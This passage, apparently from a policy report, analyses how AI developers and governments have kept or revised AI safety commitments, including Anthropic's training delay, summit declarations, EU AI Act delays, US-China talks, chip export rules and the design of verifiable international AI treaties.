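Anthropic came closer, at least with METR. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs approval before it can publish, and Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA,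 though Anthropic later became more flexible. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided the full access it promised.

On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published an estimate that was awkward for the company. It found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Amodei had called for slower progress two months before, so a company with a veto might have preferred to delay the report. But Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR had also begun the work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise, so it would probably have published something anyway.

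Evaluators could also make it easier for rivals to delay models together. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model in a close race only if it has strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could supply some of that evidence if both companies allowed it. But Anthropic needs evidence about every close rival, which would probably include Google.

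### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). No particular incident caused the delay, and Amodei said it would last longer if progress on safety was too slow. Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

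Anthropic adopted a separate waiting period for its internal work. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

When Anthropic argued for version 3.0 in February, it said that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but in November it delayed a model without asking any rival to do the same. These positions are compatible if a short delay still leaves the company near the front. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic has not promised a six-month pause, which would be a very different commitment.

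Even with the delay, Anthropic may be moving much faster than a year ago. If it stopped completely for six weeks of the year and otherwise worked at twice its earlier pace, it would make about 1.8 times as much progress as before. The real delay is smaller because it applies to only one stage of training. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, smaller-scale work continues and will make up part of the lost time.

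The 14-day wait is also modest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, 48 days later. If it finished a frontier model every 48 days, the wait would keep the newest one out of capability research about 29% of the time. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would keep each model out until after its successor was finished. Release dates only approximate when training finished, but they suggest how much stricter the proposed law would be than Anthropic's own rule.

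Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. However, the company told investors in its October share filing that it had delayed a model's initial training by more than a month. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something. It is less clear who checks the 14-day wait. Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as capability research, although METR's staff might be able to see which work used a new model.

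It is harder to hold OpenAI to its statement from the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. They gave no threshold, date or enforcement body, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the commitment.

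Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's essay. Google says the last of them ranks first on one index of coding ability. Hassabis had supported slowing down in September, but Google had not promised to do so, so its releases broke no commitment. If customers move to Google while Anthropic waits, Anthropic's investors may be less willing to accept a second delay.

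### What critics say about motive

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that smaller competitors can't afford. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, said that rules aimed at rich developers let those developers write the rules and shut others out. But the law Amodei proposes would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't apply to most small companies. It would be a heavier burden for a new company with enough money to approach the frontier but less than Anthropic has.

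Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing next to product launches and fundraising, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The September essay came 10 days before the release of Opus 5.5, and the November one 11 days after the stock listing. Anthropic had four such events between the two essays: the Opus release, the public share filing, the November models and the listing. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fell within 11 days of at least one of these events, so a date chosen at random would have had an 86% chance of falling that close to one.

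WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, but the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the publicity or doubted that the delay would be costly. A major index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and investors had known about the delay since October.

A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to Congress in October is better evidence. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change that provision.

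In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for much more, including mandatory evaluators and a limit on how quickly AI can help build its successors. According to Tech Trenches, the essay named no bill or sponsor for that limit. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the October draft may have been what the company thought Congress would pass. Anthropic's next draft for Congress should show whether it will lobby for the limits Amodei supports in public.

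## How governments have kept their AI commitments

The limits Amodei wants would depend on governments, whose own record on AI commitments since 2023 is mixed. They have seldom broken a commitment while it was in force. More often, they have openly revised their commitments or made loose ones with no deadline.

| Who promised | Commitment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Developers must report on their most powerful models (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 |
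| 27 countries and the EU | Aim to propose shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit (2024) | The Paris text contained none |
| United Kingdom | Legislate for the most powerful models (2024) | No bill |
| European Union | Duties on high-risk AI start in August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| United States and China | Hold their next AI exchange in November 2026 | Planned for 27 November, but unconfirmed |

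### The American order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected its weights and what their red-team tests had found. No known model had been trained with that much computation at the time, so this rule required little of developers at first.

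The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it. Other governments could see the repeal coming, so it was weak evidence about American honesty, but good evidence that an executive order is worth little to a partner country if the rival American party opposes it.

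The administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", but the institute kept testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements made in 2024.

Trump has consistently opposed slowing AI development. When he and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to AI incidents, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that weekend that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The White House Accord, which he signed three days later, is consistent with this position because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump has never promised to take part in a joint slowdown, so a government considering one can't accuse him of breaking such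 a promise.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four summits have produced joint texts on AI, and the number of supporters has roughly tripled.

| Summit | Supporters of the main text | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Warns of possible catastrophic harm and promises joint study of the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but didn't sign | Aims for shared thresholds for severe risks |
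| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | Lists safety among several goals; no thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary cooperation on security and trust; no thresholds |

The Seoul ministers came closest to making a promise that could restrain someone. They wanted to agree on the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no such proposals. The ministers hardly broke a promise, since they had only stated an aim, but governments were no better at meeting their deadline than many companies were at meeting theirs for safety frameworks.

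The hosts may have gained wider membership by weakening the promises. The best evidence is that China signed the vague Bletchley text but not the more specific Seoul one, and that the US signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation to New Delhi, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The US could sign a text that same week only if the text required very little of it.

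But the hosts also had different goals. France used its summit to attract investment, and India wanted developing countries to get better access to AI. Either might have given safety less space even with 28 signatories. Most of the later supporters have no frontier developers, so a strict rule on frontier models would have barely affected them, and the hosts had little reason to weaken one to win their support. Drafts showing that a host had removed a safety rule to win a particular signature would be better evidence of such a trade than the number of signatories.

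Paris also fits the idea badly, since the text was weak on safety and Britain and the United States still refused to sign it. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, complained at the summit about excessive regulation. Britain refused partly because the text did too little, while the United States refused mainly because it disliked the whole direction, so it would take different changes to bring each of them back.

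Governments have done better at keeping their modest technical promises. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, and its editors published full editions in 2025 and 2026, though TIME reported that the US declined to back the 2026 edition. The government testing institutes that formed a network in 2024 have also kept working together, under a new name that likewise leaves out "safety".

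### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election, and that July the government used the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, to say it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected to legislate within a year.

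More than two years after the manifesto, there is still no bill. The King's Speech gave no date, so ministers can say that they still intend to act. Kyle's one-year estimate, which was specific enough to check, turned out to be wrong.

The UK's delay of its AI bill is the case with the best evidence that one government's reversal affected another's. In February 2025, five weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. The government didn't confirm that motive, and it later had another reason for delay, because its bitter copyright dispute with musicians and writers had become tied to any AI law.

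It is unclear whether Britain was following the US when it refused to sign the declaration in Paris. The prime minister's spokesman said he wasn't aware of the American reasons for refusing, and the British government gave its own reasons. The two refusals became public on the same day, but that could have happened either because Britain followed the US or because each country objected to the same draft.

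### The European delay

The EU had much more to lose by changing course because the AI Act was already law. The Act's rules for high-risk AI cover uses such as hiring, lending and policing, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must manage the systems' risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. A European Commission spokesman replied that "there is no stop the clock". Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, which became law in late July 2026, days before the first of the delayed duties were due.

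| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That was true, and Chayes and Chayes expect most non-compliance to come from this kind of incapacity. But the standards were already late when the spokesman ruled out a pause, so the delay can't be the whole explanation. Companies were also lobbying hard, and governments worried that Europe was falling behind.

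There is also some evidence of American influence. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing an EU official, that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to its digital laws with the Trump administration. These discussions don't show that the EU gave in, and no public evidence shows that the Commission would have kept its timetable if Biden's order had survived. If the EU delays again once the standards are ready, the excuse that it can't keep to its timetable will be much harder to believe.

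The delay also affects frontier developers less than it might seem, because the separate duties on general-purpose models, which the Code of Practice covers, started on schedule in August 2025.

Other governments went ahead with new rules after the American reversal. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, although the government suspended fines for at least a year. California adopted SB 53 partly because there was no federal law. The reversal seems to have given hesitant governments a reason to wait, without stopping those that had already decided to act.

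### China's proposals and its companies

China has supported three of the four summit texts and made several proposals of its own. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for testing systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control. It also objects to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold back AI development elsewhere, an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

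These documents mostly describe what all countries should do. They give China few duties with a date or a measurable result, so it would be hard to show that China had broken them. China's clean record is therefore no better evidence that it keeps its commitments than the clean record of a company that has signed nothing.

China regulates its AI companies more strictly than the US regulates its own. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to assess many public chatbots and register them with the authorities, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. But the assessments focus on content the government considers harmful, and passing one doesn't show that a company would hold back a model with dangerous hacking skills. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul company pledge lack the safety frameworks they promised. This isn't a breach by the Chinese government,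 which made no such promise, though it could have required the frameworks.

Chinese advisers have also rejected American calls to slow AI development. At a Hong Kong forum held after Amodei and Altman published their November statements, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered above everything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

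The advisers don't speak for the government, but a rule that depends on Chinese developers also pausing may never take effect. An agreement on reporting incidents looks more realistic, because the speakers from China favoured safety cooperation with the US and both governments have already endorsed the idea.

### Chip rules that kept changing

American rules on selling AI chips to China have changed direction several times.

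| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits |
| January 2025 | Biden announces limits on sales to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Trump blocks the H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| May 2025 | Trump drops Biden's worldwide limits two days before companies had to comply |
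| July 2025 | Trump agrees to allow the H20 again |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the stronger H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese use of American chips in other countries |

An export rule isn't a promise to the country it restricts, so none of these changes broke a commitment to China. Allies had more reason to feel let down. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making machines in 2023 after American pressure, and their companies lost sales to China. The United States then agreed to let China buy better chips, the H200s, in return for a share of the revenue. Allies could reasonably ask for firmer terms next time, although there is no evidence that Japan or the Netherlands loosened controls because of the H200 decision.

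The fee also weakened the American argument that the controls were about security, because a 25% payment doesn't make a dangerous chip sale safer. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers have placed few orders for the H200 anyway, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. Trump has since suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A Chinese planner who expects the rules to keep changing has good reason to invest in domestic chips whatever the current rule allows.

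The latest restriction requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the US. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the restriction took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

### Talks between the US and China

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

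The current dialogue began within the US-China trade talks. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first AI discussion held as part of those talks, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞).

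Trump and Xi then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the government texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had initially agreed only to meet in the fourth quarter and later set the meeting for the 27th.

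No public source confirms that the meeting took place. The governments may have met the deadline without publicity, or the meeting may have slipped into December, which would break the Chinese wording of the commitment but not the looser fourth-quarter version. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the governments evidently didn't count that as the promised exchange if they were still planning a separate meeting eight days later.

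Meeting on time would have been easier for the US and China than deciding what the channel is for. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the November talks define what counts as a major risk and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

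An invented example shows why the channel's value depends on trust. Suppose that AI agents from one country break into a power company in the other, and that 10% of such break-ins are deliberate attacks. After 90% of accidents the first country calls to explain. If an attacker would make the same call only 20% of the time, the chance that the break-in was deliberate falls after a call from 10% to

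(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02/0.83 ≈ 2%.

If an attacker would call 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 9%. The call is then nearly useless, unless the caller also provides records that an attacker couldn't easily fake.

The American account is that the Shenzhen meeting produced a second understanding. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. The Chinese foreign ministry reported only a general aim of keeping AI under human control and named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unsafe to treat the promise as a Chinese commitment until China describes it the same way.

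The US and China have each publicly given reasons to distrust the other. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused the US of departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed. 聯合新聞網's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* reports that the ministry's complaints included the new limits on computing power, wider restrictions on investment, and sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up accused of stealing trade secrets, a charge the ministry called baseless.

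Hardly any of these complaints concern a broken AI safety promise. China objects to economic pressure and the US to Chinese hacking and alleged theft, and both would have these complaints even if no AI summit had taken place. There is no evidence that China weakened an AI safety commitment because Trump revoked Biden's order or refused to sign in Paris. Chinese retaliation has followed chip controls much more closely. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China's suspension of a ban on selling critical minerals to the US was about to expire.

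Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that he now had less room to keep his promises. Another analyst told CNA that Beijing still saw him as a check on harder-line officials. If so, China is relying on one man who leaves office in January 2029, and any understanding on AI would need support from other American officials and Congress to outlast his term.

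## Rules that help an agreement survive broken promises

Good rules can make parties to an AI agreement less tempted to break their promises and can keep the other members from leaving when one does, though no rule can guarantee that every party will comply. Negotiators can choose from several rules, each of which deals with a different problem.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Earlier example of the problem |
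|---|---|---|
| Verification | Secret breaches | Soviet biological weapons |
| Entry threshold | Fear of making a sacrifice alone | Sanctions on Italy without American oil companies |
| Escape clause with a price | A member breaks the rules or leaves over a temporary crisis | Ukraine and the landmine treaty |
| Staged obligations | Partners have no record to judge | The US and China on AI |
| Automatic penalties | A veto or years of hesitation | The Soviet veto in the Security Council |
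| Benefits reserved for members | Free-riding | Banks that left their climate alliance and lost almost nothing |

### What outsiders could check

Limits on AI training are easier to check than most promises about software, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that relies on tracking these chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the race to build AI much smarter than people. They note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips as they leave the factory, though China's growing chip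 industry would make this harder.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, but are unsure about one with 1,000. Their draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and their assumptions about chip speed can be used to estimate how long a hidden cluster would take to pass that limit.

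| Hidden H100s | Could intelligence agencies find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |

A cheater could break the proposed limit with an undetected cluster but would struggle to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which SB 53 starts to apply. A run just over the proposed limit wouldn't produce a model as capable as today's best unless training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, about 4 × 10²¹ operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve now, and the draft requires no monitoring below 10²². The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods.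 That ban would be very hard to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research.

Locating a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six ways to find out.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
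| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip ran | States may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the owner didn't declare | Analysts need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
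| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie without being caught |
| Intelligence agencies | Any of these | Other countries can't easily check their claims |

Suppose, for illustration, that each method has an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation. All six together would have a 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%, chance of exposing it. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three would have only about a 66% chance of exposing the violation. That chance would be even lower if a small, loyal team ran the secret project, because this would weaken all three remaining methods at once.

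In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspections require more trust from governments, since an inspector who can see what a chip is running may also see military or commercial secrets. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) consider customs and financial records the most feasible source of evidence, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally devices built into hardware. The most feasible methods can show where chips went, but not whether a particular model passed its safety tests.

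MIRI's draft also concentrates on training and lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously able to speed up dangerous research by much. That judgement looks out of date, since Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research by the company's own measure. An agreement signed today might require checking what people use models for as well as how developers train them. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

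### Starting together and in stages

With an entry threshold, an agreement takes effect only once enough parties have joined, so none has to hold back alone. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which took effect in January 1989, first needed ratification by 11 parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. For an AI agreement, a simple count of members would be a poor threshold, because dozens of states without a frontier developer could meet it. It would be better to require that members together account for a set share of the world's AI chips.

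A threshold that names the essential members gives each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can take effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification, so the treaty is still not in force after 30 years.

Thresholds also encourage parties to join more than they encourage members to stay. In the ten-party example based on Barrett's work, if the agreement starts only when all ten join, each party receives 6.5 by joining and nothing by refusing, so they all join. But once the agreement is in force, a member that leaves receives 9 if the others carry on. They probably will, because each still receives 5.5. The Washington Naval Treaty addressed this by releasing all members if one left, but the remaining members can still sign a new agreement, as three did in 1936.

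Splitting an agreement into stages helps when a government has no record by which to judge its partner. Suppose the government thinks its partner is 70% likely to be reliable. It gains 10 from a full agreement if the partner keeps it and loses 30 if the partner breaks it, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the government refuses. Now suppose the first stage carries a tenth of these stakes and an unreliable partner would cheat straight away. The government could then stop after losing 3, and it would still gain the full 10 from a reliable partner, so the expected value of starting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1.

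Staging the agreement works only if an unreliable partner reveals itself early. If the partner keeps the easy promises and waits to break the big ones, as in Sobel's model of reputation, the government learns nothing from the first stage. The remaining stages are then worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 27 = −1.8, and the government should refuse to continue. Early stages should therefore include a term that a cheat would find hard to accept, such as an inspection of a sensitive site.

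### What a temporary exit should cost

In 2001 the political economists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled escape clauses in trade agreements. Governments can't predict when an industry at home will demand protection, and a rigid agreement might force them to choose between protecting that industry and staying in the agreement. An escape clause spares them that choice, but using it has to carry a penalty, or they will use it whenever the rule is inconvenient. Accepting the penalty also shows the other members that the government intends to return to the rules.

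Suppose an AI agreement requires regular inspections, and a member that suspends them for a month does 8 units of harm to the other members. The suspension is worth 2 units to that member in an ordinary month and 20 in a crisis.

| Fee for a month's suspension | Ordinary month | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends | Suspends |
| 8 | Complies | Suspends and pays |
| 25 | Complies | Complies, or cheats or leaves to avoid the fee |

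A fee of 8 works best, because the member then suspends inspections only when it gains more than the others lose. The escape clauses in developers' safety frameworks are much closer to the top row. The conditions in Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's clause take some effort to meet, but each company decides whether it has met them. A deposit or a fixed end date would make the clauses harder to abuse.

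Escape clauses work better for rules about inspections and reporting deadlines than for rules about releasing dangerous models. If a suspended rule would have stopped a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, no realistic fee could compensate for the harm.

A formal penalty can also make people more tolerant of a breach. In *Pricing Compliance*, Brewster (2013) argues that a penalty can partly replace the damage a breach does to a state's reputation, whereas most scholars assume it adds to that damage. If a treaty sets a modest remedy and a state pays it, other governments may conclude that the state has behaved acceptably. Because nobody can force a state to pay, the payment may even look like a sign of cooperation. Observers may come to care less about whether a state breaks the treaty's main rules (a "breach", in Brewster's terms) than about whether it refuses to accept the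 treaty's procedure or remedy (a "violation").

For example, suppose that a state would gain 10 by breaking a rule but lose trust worth 12, so it complies. The members then add a fine of 4. If the loss of trust stayed at 12, the state would lose 16 in total by breaking the rule. But if observers think that paying the fine settles the matter, and the loss of trust falls to 5, the state would lose only 9, so it breaks the rule.

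The American steel tariffs of March 2002 show how small the penalty for a breach can be. The United States introduced them under the trade rules' escape clause, and the World Trade Organization's final ruling, in November 2003, found them unlawful. The US government lifted them the next month, before the European Union could retaliate. It had protected its steelmakers for about 20 months and owed nothing for that time, because the organisation's remedies apply only to the future.

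Brewster doesn't claim that formal penalties always have this effect, since a penalty that removes the whole gain from a breach can make people take the rule more seriously. The article's examples are trade and investment agreements, and people may be less willing to accept payment for a dangerous AI release. Still, the objection suggests a problem with SB 53, because a large developer could treat its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation as a minor expense. If a rule made the developer withdraw the model until it had completed the tests, people would be less likely to think the developer could simply pay to break the rule.

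Even a harsh penalty does little if members hesitate to impose it. The snapback mechanism in the Iran deal addressed this by requiring a vote to stop the penalty rather than to start it. Scher and colleagues mention an AI equivalent, in which chips would stop working unless several parties regularly renewed their licences. A state that broke the agreement would lose its computing power as soon as one party declined to renew. But a party could refuse to renew because of an unrelated trade dispute, and a technical fault could shut down services that people rely on. Limiting each lapse to a small share of a country's chips would reduce the harm from such refusals and faults, and would allow a smaller penalty for a smaller breach.

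### How the Montreal Protocol kept its members

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of an agreement that expanded, became stricter and survived serious breaches. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. The original text required richer countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the late 1990s, but by 1992 members had agreed that those countries would end almost all use by 1996. Members could vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, without asking every government to ratify the change.

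Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of some products that contained the chemicals. A non-member that could show it was meeting the limits could still trade. Several accounts credit these rules with persuading South Korea, a major exporter of manufactured goods, to join in 1992. The threat of restrictions was credible because enforcing them protected members' own industries.

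The Montreal Protocol's trade limits alone might have looked like punishment to poorer countries, which had done little to damage the ozone layer. The treaty gave developing countries that used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to cover the additional costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

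The members were also lenient when others admitted that they couldn't comply. In 1995 Russia and some of its neighbours said that they would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members kept them in the agreement and supported international funding for Russia's phase-out, but asked for better data and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. The offer of help also came with a threat, because the members could have suspended Russia's trading rights under the protocol. Russia closed its last factories making CFCs, the most important group of these chemicals, by the end of 2000.

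This approach works less well against secret breaches. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The breach went unnoticed for years, but the agreement survived, and the ozone layer could still recover.

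Several conditions made this success easier than it would be for AI:

- **Substitutes existed.** Companies could sell other chemicals for most uses. A developer that holds back its best model may have nothing equally profitable to sell.
- **Acting alone was worthwhile.** The US government estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if no other country did the same.
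- **The air kept a record.** A secretly trained model leaves no such trace.
- **Late correction helped.** Ozone damage builds up slowly, whereas nobody can recall a model once others have copied its weights.

Downs and colleagues argue that most of the early cuts came before ratification. This argument is weaker for China and India, which made their cuts later and with help from the fund.

AI chips resemble CFCs in that only a few companies make the best ones, so members of an agreement could refuse to sell them to outsiders. But this threat is probably weaker against China now, because American export controls have already pushed it towards making its own chips. Chip sales and shared computing power may still attract states that have neither a chip industry nor a frontier AI developer.

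### Two proposed treaties for AI

MIRI's draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, possibly for decades. Scholefield and colleagues propose a more permissive "conditional AI safety treaty", which would let developers continue unless auditors found a model's risk unacceptable.

| | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The US and China form the first governing council; only members may buy AI chips freely | The US and China must belong; shared benefits and trade encourage others |
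| Limit | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, with some exceptions | Oversight above a limit that national AI safety institutes set |
| Checking | Registered chips and permanent inspectors | Audits of models, security and management; tracking of chips |
| Response to danger | Sanctions, seizure of chips or military action | The state must pause the model |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and removal or destruction of large chip clusters | No rule proposed |

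**Joining.** None of the 15 articles in MIRI's draft sets a minimum number of states that must join before it takes effect. In practice, it couldn't work without both the United States and China, because they are the first two members of its council, which decides by consensus. Scholefield and colleagues also set no minimum. If the final text had none, general treaty law would delay the start until every state that negotiated it had agreed to be bound, so any of them could block it unless they had arranged otherwise.

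To check compliance, MIRI's draft agreement gives members 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² operations, so either country could obstruct the other's ordinary commercial work.

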